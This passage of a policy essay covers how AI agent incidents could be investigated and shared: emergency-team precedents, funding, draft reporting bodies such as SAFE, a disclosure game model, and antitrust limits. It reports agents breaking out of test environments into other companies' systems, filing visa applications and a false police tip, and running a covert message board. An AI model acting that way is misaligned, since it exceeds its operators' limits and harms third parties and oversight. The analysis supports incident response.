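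### Emergency teams after the Morris worm

Exercises also show which organisations can't investigate an AI incident alone. These could include a start-up with two security engineers or a company that has never run an AI agent. They need others to lend them experts, tools or computing power, or to do analysis for them. Computer security has a long-established system for this kind of assistance.

On 2 November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer across the early internet. It spread much more aggressively than he intended and, by a common but rough estimate, overloaded 6,000 machines, about a tenth of the network. Programmers at Berkeley, MIT and elsewhere quickly analysed the worm and wrote fixes, but struggled to distribute them because many sites had disconnected themselves for safety and could no longer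 receive email. Within weeks, the US defence research agency DARPA funded the Computer Emergency Response Team, a permanent team at Carnegie Mellon University, to coordinate responses to such emergencies.

Other organisations set up teams, each responsible for a defined group of users. In October 1989, another worm spread through networks belonging to NASA and the US Department of Energy, and the teams found that they coordinated badly. In 1990 several of them founded the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), which now has more than 700 member teams in companies, universities and governments. FIRST mainly helps its members find one another, and it can't order them to do anything. Existing members have to sponsor each new team, which gives members some reason to trust one another.

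Suppose a hospital in Norway finds that a computer at a Brazilian university is attacking it. The hospital's security team looks up the university's team, or Brazil's national team if the university has none. It sends the computer's address, the relevant log lines and the times of the attack, with the time zone. It also asks for help, perhaps with blocking the traffic and copying the disk, and marks how widely the recipient may share the message. The Brazilian team checks the report, contacts the computer's owner and replies with what it has found. Often it can only try to persuade the owner to act, but owners have good reason to cooperate, since they usually don't want an intruder on their computer either.

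That motive will be weaker when the attacking agent belongs to the company receiving the request. Politics can also interfere with assistance. FIRST suspended its Russian and Belarusian members in March 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine. An AI network that included Chinese developers could easily split in a similar way.

### Help for small developers and victims

Emergency teams can already handle part of an AI incident, because an agent's attack looks like an ordinary intrusion to the victim. They can examine the victim's machines and warn others, but few can search thousands of transcripts or rerun a model. An AI assistance network would need to add those services, and each client would need help with whatever it can't do itself.

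A small developer short of staff could borrow investigators for a few weeks, preferably from government institutes or independent evaluators, whose people would get practice in the joint exercises. Engineers at the largest developers have the most relevant experience, but few start-ups would want a competitor reading their training records. A shortage of computing power is easier to fix with credits. These should come from a pool, so that no single company can set the pace of an investigation, as OpenAI could.

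The hardest problem is lack of access to the model. Many small companies build agents on a model rented from a larger developer, so they have their own prompts and tool logs but not the weights or the raw chain of thought. If such an agent misbehaves, the small company could send the developer the full context up to the harmful action. The developer would rerun the model on that context a few hundred times and report how many times it took the action, along with the exact model version and settings. This would keep the weights secret and still help the small company find out whether the fault lay in the model or in its own software. An independent institute should repeat some of the runs, because the developer has a stake in the result.

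Affected third parties are worse off than small developers because they have neither the model nor the transcripts. The Mitiga co-founder writing in TechRadar points out that none of the outside victims between July and October was training or evaluating an advanced agent when an agent reached it. The US agencies' guide is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate such agents. Under the guide, a developer should notify the parties it has affected and revoke the credentials it controls. A victim has to revoke its own stolen credentials and search for anything the agent left behind, such as a new application with access to its accounts or a note meant for other agents.

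After notifying a victim that an agent got into its database, the developer should follow up within a day or so with the exact times, the addresses the agent used, the accounts it accessed, a list of the files it read or changed, and the relevant part of the transcript. It should also name an engineer who will answer questions. The victim can then check this information against its own logs and report any discrepancies, which would also help the developer's investigation. If the victim has no security staff, its national emergency team could do this on its behalf, provided that every developer has given the team a contact who answers at night.

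### Who should pay

In practice, victims pay for their own investigations unless they have insurance or win compensation later. This is unfair when somebody else's agent caused the incident. It is also bad for the investigation, because a small company that can't afford a specialist will probably wipe the affected machines and get back to work, destroying evidence that the developer and its rivals could have used.

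The developer whose agent caused the harm should ultimately bear the cost. But the victim needs help before anyone has established whose agent it was, and it may not want to hire investigators chosen by the company it suspects. A common fund could pay first and recover the money once the cause is clear. The largest developers could easily finance it. If ten incidents a year each needed as much computing as the inquiry at OpenAI, the computing would cost about $4 million a year, or less than $700,000 for each of six companies. Staff would cost more, but still little for companies that spend billions on training. A start-up with $5 million in the bank would spend 8% of it on computing for just one such inquiry.

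Governments also have reasons to contribute. The US government funded the first emergency team, and its National Nuclear Security Administration pays PNNL to develop and run the nuclear exercises because smuggled uranium anywhere is a problem for the United States. The European Union has gone further with its Cybersecurity Reserve, which pays private companies in advance to be ready to help after a major cyberattack. Public money would make an AI fund less dependent on the companies under investigation.

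Free help could also make developers careless about logging if they expect outsiders to step in when something goes wrong. The fund could require developers to keep a minimum set of records and take part in an exercise each year before they can use it. Victims should not have to meet any such conditions, since most will not have heard of the fund until they need it.

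## Groups now drafting common procedures for AI

Nobody has yet set up an equivalent of the ITWG for AI incidents, but several groups are writing rules that could become common procedures. They include a coalition of security and chip companies, the leading developers themselves and two government bodies. Readers can compare them by who belongs, how each group decides, whether its rules cover evidence as well as reporting, whether it runs exercises or lends help, and what happens to a member that ignores it.

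### A reporting exchange without the main developers

The most detailed proposal is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software projects, published the draft for comment on 4 August 2026. The foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) credits Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat with most of the drafting. All five belong to the Open Secure AI Alliance, which was a week old at the time, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026).

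Members would send SAFE confidential reports of incidents and near-misses. SAFE would look for failures that recur across companies and publish recommendations, including tests and detection rules that others could reuse. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* lists three events that members would have to report:

- an AI system accesses or exploits somebody else's system without authorisation
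- it breaches confidential information
- it keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that the activity is unauthorised

A developer would have to report such an event even if its model believed it was in a simulation. This is a good rule because what the model believed is one of the hardest questions in the investigation, and the duty to report shouldn't depend on it. Anthropic attributed its models' break-ins in July to such a belief and later withdrew much of that explanation.

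The three triggers would have covered the Hugging Face break-in and the incidents in Irregular's tests, but they fit some other cases badly. Anthropic's model submitted visa applications and sent the police a false tip, presumably through channels open to anyone, so it may not have accessed anything without authorisation. OpenAI's agents set up their message board in a package store that belonged to OpenAI, though the board might count as one of the near-misses that members would also have to report. The US agencies' definition of a control incident covers all of these cases more easily, because it depends on whether the agent breached its operator's limits. SAFE's drafters should adopt it as a fourth trigger.

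Members would notify affected organisations as soon as possible. Cybersecurity Dive reports that they would have 72 hours to tell customers about a credible exposure of their data. Members would also send SAFE a confidential report within four business days, publish a preliminary report within 30 days and provide an update on repairs within 90.

In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in on Monday 20 July. If SAFE's deadlines had run from that day, OpenAI would have had to send SAFE a confidential report by 24 July, publish a preliminary report by 19 August and provide an update on repairs by 18 October. OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July but didn't publish its technical report until 26 August, a week after the 30-day deadline. The outside investigators had received most of their transcripts only on their last visit, on 15 and 16 August, so a good report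 by 19 August would have been difficult, but a basic account of the facts would have been possible.

This timetable largely avoids the problem the Frontier Model Forum warned about, because the early reports don't require a finished root-cause analysis. However, the 30-day deadline is subject to "security, legal and investigative constraints". A developer that expects a lawsuit could probably use that exception to delay its report for a long time.

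SAFE would also have members preserve evidence: prompts, agent traces (roughly, transcripts), tool calls, and the identities, permissions and credentials the agent used. These records show what an agent did, but the list in Axios leaves out the weights, random seeds and training records that an investigator would need to test explanations for its behavior.

The drafters modelled SAFE on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects confidential reports that pilots and others choose to send. Justin Boitano, a vice president at Nvidia, told Axios that the software around an agent can serve as its flight recorder. In American aviation, a separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents and reads the flight recorders. SAFE would combine NASA's role with part of the Board's. It would review incidents across models, safeguards, tools and human operations,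 but neither the Linux Foundation nor Axios mentions a right for its reviewers to obtain a member's records.

The main weakness is the alliance's membership. NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* reports more than 120 members, but OpenAI and Anthropic were not among them when the draft came out. Of the drafters, Hugging Face was a victim, Cisco and CrowdStrike sell security products, and Nvidia sells chips to nearly everyone. All of them benefit from knowing more about other companies' incidents. Another Nvidia executive told Axios that there had been "very little pushback", but this is weaker evidence of support because two of the companies with the most to disclose had not joined. The alliance doesn't appear to have published a final version since August or announced that either developer has joined.

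The Linux Foundation promises independent governance, in which no single vendor or part of the industry controls the findings. Government agencies could take part as "non-controlling observers". The foundation presents SAFE as a way to learn from incidents rather than to enforce anything. It doesn't explain how the group would settle disagreements among its members.

### The leading developers' own arrangements

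The developers missing from SAFE already exchange information through the Frontier Model Forum. All four companies whose models broke out of Irregular's tests are members. Their March 2025 agreement covers three kinds of information: flaws that could compromise a model, threats such as attempts to steal or tamper with one, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, including the ability to act autonomously. Recipients can use the information only for nine listed purposes, all related to safety and security. The forum also built legal and technical arrangements to protect trade secrets and comply with competition law. Any group of rivals investigating incidents together would need such arrangements.

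But the members did not design the agreement for investigations. Its nine purposes include incident response, but only in the sense of improving a company's plans in advance, and they do not include helping a competitor establish what went wrong. The agreement might not have covered Irregular's mistake either, since the flaw was in a test environment and not in a model, although the members could have shared what their agents did as evidence of a dangerous capability. In the published accounts, OpenAI learned about its model's break-in from Irregular and not through the Forum.

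The Forum says the first year of sharing led to concrete safety improvements at its members, but its brief of May 2026 gives no examples. That month, the Forum told a NIST workshop that it has no role in mandatory incident reporting. In the brief, it argues that sharing should stay separate from mandatory reporting because companies would share less if telling the group about a problem could trigger a legal duty to report it. It recommends voluntary channels for many near-misses for a similar reason. Voluntary channels are probably right for near-misses, but they leave outsiders with no way to tell whether a company has shared anything.

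Three members of the Forum are now planning a second body. In July, Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American organisation that would test the most powerful models before release. He based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokerage firms (Rubio-Licht, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, 2026). OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on such a body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026).

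Nine days later, The Information reported in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* that the companies hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. They have tentatively named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026) says in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the companies first wanted a body under federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. A later, unconfirmed report from a news aggregator says they founded the authority in October.

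The authority would set standards for reporting safety incidents, support outside testing of models before release and certify auditors. Certification may be the most useful for investigations, because no other candidate body plans to determine who is qualified to examine a developer's records. 李 reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of the plans, that the organisers have considered Beth Barnes, the founder and chief executive of METR, as a scientific adviser, although they had not approached everyone on their list. She would bring well-suited experience, but if she kept her job at METR, she would be advising a body set up by companies that METR investigates.

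FINRA is a misleading model for a private body. It can fine brokers or bar them from the industry, and these powers work because US law requires most firms that deal in securities with the public to belong to it. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises FINRA. The developers would be copying FINRA's structure without the law behind it, so a developer that left their authority could go on selling its models. The developers have not said what enforcement powers the authority would have.

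Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* reports. He objects to letting a few companies write the guardrails, not to guardrails themselves. The plans give him some reason for concern. The organisers had not decided on membership, and they didn't expect to include Meta or many developers of open models in the first round of assessments, although the standards might later apply to them. Competition law could also restrict what the authority does. The chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission is "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026).

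李 cites a person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum and doubted that another organisation would solve the problem, because companies and policymakers sometimes create one in response to worries about risk. The Forum already has a staff, a legal agreement and three more of the relevant developers. The organisers should explain why they can't extend it.

Some of the same companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The six signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is not a member of the Forum. The one-page text mainly concerns internal controls, outside auditors and oversight by each company's board, but the companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. The National Law Review points out that the Accord has no penalties, appoints no agency to supervise compliance and doesn't require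 anyone to publish an audit.

Officials met the companies on 3 December to set dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year, and to set minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. These dates make the Accord more concrete, but they all concern work inside each company. The White House statement, as CNA reports it, gives no date for any common standard, including one for investigations. The auditors could still help if all six companies asked them to check the same list of preserved records, because an investigator would then know what to expect at each company.

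Canada, France and four other governments signed the Paris call for AI safety and security, along with ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the signatories promised to develop common technical standards and warn one another early. But Google, Meta and the US and Chinese governments have not signed, and it is unclear how the signatories would enforce their promises.

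### What governments have written so far

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, has the only finished text that an international expert group has agreed on. The text, *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), lists 29 items that a report on an AI incident can contain, seven of them mandatory.

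The drafters collected 88 possible items from four existing sources: an OECD scheme for classifying AI systems, a public database of AI incidents, a portal for product recalls and a monitor that finds incidents in the news. They kept items that appeared in at least three of the four, then added some that seemed essential. The expert group discussed the work at four meetings between February and October 2024, and the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body, approved it that December. The nuclear scientists took much longer to get an IAEA guide.

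The choice of sources also explains why the framework is of little use to investigators. Product recalls and news stories contain almost no forensic evidence, so a list built from them was unlikely to cover it. Perset and colleagues acknowledge that authorities may need further guidelines to get information about causes from people with privileged access. The framework is for reporting and doesn't set out what a developer should do after an incident.

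The OECD report defines an incident by its harm, such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of rights or damage to property. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is a *hazard*. If an agent escapes from its test environment, looks around and does nothing else, the event would be at most a hazard under the OECD definition but might be a control incident under the US agencies' definition. Two countries could therefore count the same event differently. The frontier developers had little part in the work. The report's acknowledgments name several dozen experts, including people from Microsoft and IBM, but none from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta.

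In the United States, NIST began with a workshop in May 2026 that drew more than 400 participants from companies, government, universities and civil society. It summarised the results and its plans in Internal Report 8621. According to MeriTalk, NIST wants to adapt its general incident-response guide in two parts. Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI. Part B, which NIST has described only as a possibility, would cover misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions. Anthropic's visa case would fall under Part B, so a revised guide without that part would omit many of the incidents that existing guidance handles worst. NIST also planned a separate document on agents that exceed their task during training and evaluation. The ten US practices of October match that description.

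Internal Report 8621 also proposes two groups. The SI Incident Management Community of Interest would let a wide range of organisations exchange lessons and influence later guidance, possibly through workshops and tabletop exercises. Task Group 8 would be narrower. Organisations that develop or evaluate highly capable agents would use it to discuss monitoring, containment and incident response. NIST would convene it through its AI Consortium. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* says the company already participates in the consortium.

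Task Group 8 therefore has a good chance of bringing the right engineers together. But its planned job is only to discuss challenges and strategies, not to adopt a procedure, and NIST has set no deadline for any of this work.

NIST also has a problem with its AI centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) describes a small office with no permanent leader that has stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Computing for one inquiry like the one at OpenAI would use 4% of CAISSI's annual funding. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked the centre's leaders to report informally to a White House office.

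Some people think this could bring the centre more influence and money. But a developer might hesitate to give sensitive evidence to an office that answers informally to politicians, and a European or Chinese company would have even more reason to. This matters less for guidance on logging, which anyone can read and criticise, than for an investigation whose records must stay confidential.

In June, ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invited companies, governments, academics and civil society to help write a standard through INCITS, an accredited American committee for information technology. Unlike most of the other groups, INCITS has an established consensus process. But its new project covers all risk management for advanced AI, so incident investigation would be at most a small part of it.

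### Which candidate comes nearest

The table gives each candidate's answers to the five questions.

| Candidate | Who belongs | How it decides | Rules on evidence | Exercises or help | If a member ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | Open to developers, users, suppliers and researchers; OpenAI and Anthropic were outside the alliance in August | Public comments on a draft; no method announced for settling disputes | Yes, but mainly for records from the software around the model | Joint analysis and guidance; no exercises announced | No enforcement planned |
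| Frontier Model Forum | Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Voluntary agreement among members | No | Shares findings and safety resources | No published penalty |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic; wider membership undecided | Undecided | Reporting standards planned; none announced on evidence | Would support testing and certify auditors | Powers not set out |
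| White House Accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Regular meetings, with no stated rule | No | No | No legal penalty |
| OECD framework | Governments, advised by experts | Experts discuss; governments approve | No | No | Nothing: countries choose whether to use it |
| NIST's Task Group 8 and community of interest (planned) | Organisations that build or test agents; a wider group in the community | Discussion; NIST writes the guidance | Planned work on logging and forensic evidence | Tabletop exercises possible | Guidance is voluntary |

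SAFE comes closest to being a consensus body for investigation, though so far only on paper. It is the only candidate that combines a duty to preserve specific evidence with a timetable and a plan for neutral analysis across companies. But without the largest developers, it would mostly receive reports from victims and from companies that use other people's models, so it would learn much more about what agents had done to its members than about why.

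NIST could give SAFE's draft to Task Group 8 and ask the developers to object to particular clauses. OpenAI might say that four business days is too short, or Anthropic might say that agent traces reveal too much about its tests. The drafters would have to answer each objection, as they would in a body that works by rough consensus. The group could also add the missing records, such as model versions, seeds and hashes of the weights. NIST should host the meetings without controlling the result, and the chair should work for neither a developer nor the White House. Experts from other governments would also have to be able to join, or the procedure would remain American.

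None of the six could do much about a developer that signed up and then ignored the rules. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil rights group, told Rubio-Licht that outside evaluators can't change how companies behave unless somebody also has a duty to fix the problems they find. The same applies to investigators.

SAFE could put pressure on developers in a way that their own groups cannot, because its draft also invites their suppliers and customers to join, namely cloud providers and operators of critical infrastructure. A cloud provider or an electricity company could write SAFE's evidence and reporting rules into its contracts, and a developer that broke them would risk losing the contract. This would work best against small developers, since few customers could do without the largest ones.

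## Trade secrets and competition law

A common procedure would require developers to tell competitors about their failures. A developer that does this gets awkward questions from customers and may reveal how its systems work, while its competitors learn how to avoid the same failure. A simple game-theoretic model shows when disclosure would still be worthwhile.

### The disclosure game

Suppose five developers each have one incident per round and decide whether to disclose it. Disclosing lowers a developer's own payoff by 3 and raises each of the other four developers' payoffs by 1. If all five disclose, each gains 4 from the others' disclosures and loses 3 from its own, for a net gain of 1. If all five conceal, each gets 0.

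Each developer still does better by concealing, whatever the others do. Concealing gets it 4 rather than 1 if the other four disclose, and 0 rather than −3 if they conceal. In a single round, all five should therefore conceal, although they would all be better off if they all disclosed. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) quotes Amanda Askell and colleagues, who similarly described the race between AI developers as a *collective action problem*.

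Repeated rounds can change this. Let δ be the weight that a developer puts on the next round compared with the present one, and suppose that all sharing ends for good once anyone is caught concealing. A developer that always discloses gets 1 + δ + δ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − δ). A developer that conceals gets 4 now and nothing afterwards. Disclosure therefore holds if

1/(1 − δ) ≥ 4, or δ ≥ 0.75

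If others detect concealment only with probability *p*, a concealer saves 3 now and risks losing the future rounds, which are worth δ/(1 − δ). Disclosure then holds if

3 ≤ *p*δ/(1 − δ), or δ ≥ 3/(3 + *p*)

If others detect half of all concealments (*p* = 0.5), the threshold for δ is 6/7, or about 0.86. A developer that sees a 20% chance in each round of leaving the group, whether because a competitor buys it or for some other reason, has a δ of at most 0.8. It would therefore disclose if detection were certain but conceal at *p* = 0.5. The actual chance of detection may be lower, since the two victims that Anthropic reached in July hadn't noticed its models' break-ins. If others detect one concealment in ten, the threshold is about 0.97.

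The cost of disclosure matters even more than detection:

| Cost to the discloser | Threshold if detection is certain | Threshold if detection is a coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

Reducing the cost from 3 to 2 outweighs halving the chance of detection, which is the best argument for working on confidentiality.

The model leaves out differences in the number and severity of incidents, and a developer with many embarrassing ones loses more by sharing than it gains. It also leaves out victims and the public, who benefit from disclosure even when competitors learn nothing from it. A developer can avoid having anything to conceal by not searching its records. The threat to end all sharing isn't very credible, because carrying it out would also hurt the four honest developers, who would be tempted to forgive. Even above the threshold, developers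 that expect one another to conceal will all keep concealing, so somebody has to get sharing started.

### What a competitor could learn

In US and EU law, a trade secret is roughly information that is valuable because others don't know it, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A developer that gives such information to a competitor without a confidentiality agreement can lose legal protection for it.

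Raw chains of thought are sensitive because a competitor can train its own model on them, a technique called *distillation*. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained several smaller open models on about 800,000 examples produced with its R1 model, many of them containing worked-out reasoning, and the smaller models became much better at mathematics and programming. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) mentions a Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together to stop Chinese companies from replicating their models.

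The risk that a competitor would train a model on the transcripts is a good reason not to send it 1,300 of them in full, which would contain billions of words of reasoning. It is a weaker reason for capping a public report at thirty short excerpts, as OpenAI did, since nobody could train a useful model on even a hundred. An excerpt might still reveal something else, such as how the developer rewards its models.

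Training records can show which data and methods a developer uses and which experiments failed, and a competitor could save months by not repeating the failures. Someone who tests an unreleased model learns what the developer's next product will do and perhaps roughly when it will be ready. Felstead notes that this could also create a problem under competition law, because a competitor can infer market-sensitive facts from the model even if nobody tells it the release date.

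### Showing evidence without giving it away

A *neutral third party* can receive evidence from several developers, compare it and send back only the findings. After Irregular's faulty test, for example, a government institute could have compared the four developers' transcripts. The Frontier Model Forum already plays a similar role for information about threats and flaws. But the third party then holds all the developers' secrets, so it needs better security than a small research group usually has.

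A *clean team* is a small group that may read a competitor's sensitive information on behalf of its own company but may pass on only agreed conclusions. Companies use clean teams when they plan a merger, because they must keep competing until the deal closes. The members are usually outside lawyers and consultants, or employees not involved in sales. In an AI investigation, members should not train models or plan products, and they might agree to stay out of such work for a year afterwards. But the people who best understand an agent's transcript often train models, and an engineer can't forget a clever training method after reading about it. Retired engineers and academics would be a better choice.

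With *on-site reading*, the material stays on the developer's machines. This suits raw reasoning and model weights, and it worked at OpenAI, where outside investigators eventually read more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. But the developer controls the computers and the hours of access, so the terms need to guarantee both.

*Staged redaction* produces several versions of the same report. Investigators see everything, other developers get a version without the commercial details, and the public gets a shorter one. The removals can be very small. Wijk and colleagues write the name of one of the main organisers on the agents' message board as PHASEONE[big], because OpenAI treated the second part as intellectual property. Readers can follow what this agent did just as well without it. Investigators should mark every removal, as the brackets do here.

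The *Traffic Light Protocol* is a set of labels for saying who may see a message. FIRST, the association of computer emergency teams, maintains it, and the sender chooses the label:

| Label | Who may see the information |
|---|---|
| RED | Only the individual people who receive it |
| AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| AMBER | The same, plus the organisation's clients who need to know |
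| GREEN | The wider community, but not the public |
| CLEAR | Anyone |

In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI could have marked information about the package store's flaw RED when it told the store's maker, and CLEAR once customers had installed the repair. The labels are quick to use and security staff already know them. But they mostly govern who can see information and do little to limit how recipients use it. For example, a developer's training staff might decide that they, too, need to know how a competitor's agent reasons. The labels therefore work best with a contract that limits use, such as the Forum's agreement, which lists nine permitted purposes.

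These remedies suit different kinds of evidence, so a protocol should specify which remedy applies to each kind. Developers can share logs and attack addresses under AMBER+STRICT. Raw reasoning should stay on site, and a neutral party should do any comparison between developers' models.

### What competition law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law on agreements between companies, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, explains that courts apply one of two tests. Price fixing and dividing up a market are illegal *per se*, which means courts won't consider justifications for them. Courts judge most other agreements under the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

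Section 1 of the Sherman Act requires an agreement, so a developer that decides alone to delay a model doesn't violate it. Courts normally judge exchanges of information under the rule of reason. However, if competitors tell one another their future prices, a court can treat the exchange as evidence of a hidden agreement, even if they never explicitly agreed on anything.

Safety may not count as a benefit under antitrust law. In 1978 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, supposedly because low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. An expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) says the ruling arguably prevents agencies from offsetting harm to competition with other kinds of benefits. On that reading, developers couldn't defend an agreement to hold back products by proving that it made AI safer. They can defend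 sharing the cause of an incident much more easily, because each can still release whatever it likes afterwards.

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and "concerted practices" that restrict competition by object or effect. A concerted practice needs no agreement in the ordinary sense, and a single meeting can be enough. A company that only listens while a competitor describes its pricing plans can be liable unless it objects. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines are strictest about future prices, planned output and features of future products that matter to customers. An agreement that restricts competition can still be lawful if it brings real improvements, passes a fair share of them to consumers, goes no further than necessary and leaves enough competition. Under the guidelines, companies can also use clean teams and independent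 trustees to limit what competitors learn.

The closest parallel to the position of AI developers is a case about diesel cars. Engineers from Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group met regularly to discuss technology for cleaning exhaust gases. In 2021 the Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen a total of €875 million because the companies had agreed not to compete on cleaning exhaust gases better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission told the companies that other parts of their technical cooperation were acceptable, including a common design for the filler neck and joint work on dosing software. AI developers could similarly agree on a log format, but not on limiting their safety testing.

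| What competitors exchange or agree | Likely position in the US and EU |
|---|---|
| Attack addresses, exploited flaws and repairs | Normally defensible |
| What an agent did and why, without commercial details | Normally defensible |
| Common rules for logs and custody, open to all and voluntary | Normally defensible |
| Abilities of an unreleased model | Uncertain: share only what the investigation needs, preferably through a clean team |
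| Prices, customers, training budgets, planned output or release dates | Risky even without an agreement to act on them |
| A joint promise to delay a release or stop training | Very risky: a US court might find it illegal per se, and the EU could treat it as a restriction by object |

An investigating body could violate competition law by accident. If it finds that training on impossible tasks makes agents more likely to break out, it can tell all five developers, and each can then decide whether to retrain its models. But if the five agree not to release any models for two months, they have restricted output. Coordinating through an independent body doesn't necessarily avoid this problem. Felstead discusses a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers hire the same auditor and promise to pause when any one of them fails a test. He thinks this could work like a coordinated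 limit on output, although objective tests and an independent auditor would strengthen the case for judging it under the rule of reason. If a law required the pause, complying with it wouldn't break US antitrust law. An investigation protocol should therefore end with the findings and leave product decisions to each company.

### The protection that already exists

US developers can reduce their antitrust exposure by using the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, a 1993 law on joint research. The Act guarantees that qualifying joint ventures will be judged under the rule of reason. For ventures that notify the government, it also limits damages to the actual loss, whereas private antitrust plaintiffs can normally recover three times their loss. The Act covers testing and the "collection, exchange, and analysis" of research information, which describes much of an investigation.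 Developers would have to sign a contract to be sure of its protection, and it doesn't cover agreements that restrict output. The Act also protects organisations that write standards, provided that they are open and balanced and allow appeals, but this protection doesn't extend to the companies that take part in them.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 goes further and provides a full antitrust exemption. Private companies can exchange *cyber threat indicators*, such as the address an attack came from, and *defensive measures*, and can help each other investigate cybersecurity threats. The Act doesn't permit them to fix prices, divide markets or exchange plans for future competition. Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) adds that companies keep trade-secret protection for the information they share.

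The exemption probably covers much of the evidence from the Hugging Face break-in, including the stolen credentials and the flaws the agents used. Whether it covers the agents' reasoning or the way OpenAI trained them is less clear. Anthropic's visa-application incident probably falls outside the exemption, because the model used a public form and did not threaten any computer system. Felstead sees some merit in the argument that safety research already fits the Act's wording, but recommends that Congress say so explicitly.

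The Act has also been hard to rely on. It expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress revived it on 12 November until the end of January 2026, when it lapsed again for a few days. According to Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026), the next extension, signed on 3 February, applied retroactively, but companies deciding whether to share information during the gap could not have counted on that. The current extension runs only to 11 December 2026. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the House of Representatives has passed a defence bill that would extend the Act to 2035 and add a definition of AI. In early November the Senate had not begun debating its version. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) identifies Senator Rand Paul, who wants changes to protect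 free speech, as the main obstacle to a long renewal.

A common procedure shouldn't depend on this exemption. Developers could use it to share threat indicators while it remains in force, and design the rest of the procedure to pass antitrust law's ordinary rule of reason.

### Does safety work need a waiver?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in September that developers should slow down and would need a narrow antitrust waiver for some safety discussions. Two days later, Sam Altman said OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. The next day, OpenAI's head of global policy, Chris Lehane, compared the company's talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind to airlines' cooperation on safety.

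Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust work, said on 17 September that the department would meet with any leading developer that had a concern, but none had asked, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. He was considering whether to update a 2014 policy statement in which the department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

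Other officials were less welcoming. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson as saying that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would keep competitors out. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said that legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that by October the companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026), published in the Washington Monthly, calls the request a ruse and proposes structured safety talks instead.

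Developers probably need a law before they can safely promise one another to slow down, but they almost certainly don't need one to compare logs after a break-in. Much of this argument treats the two questions as one. Miller, an antitrust lawyer, also argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

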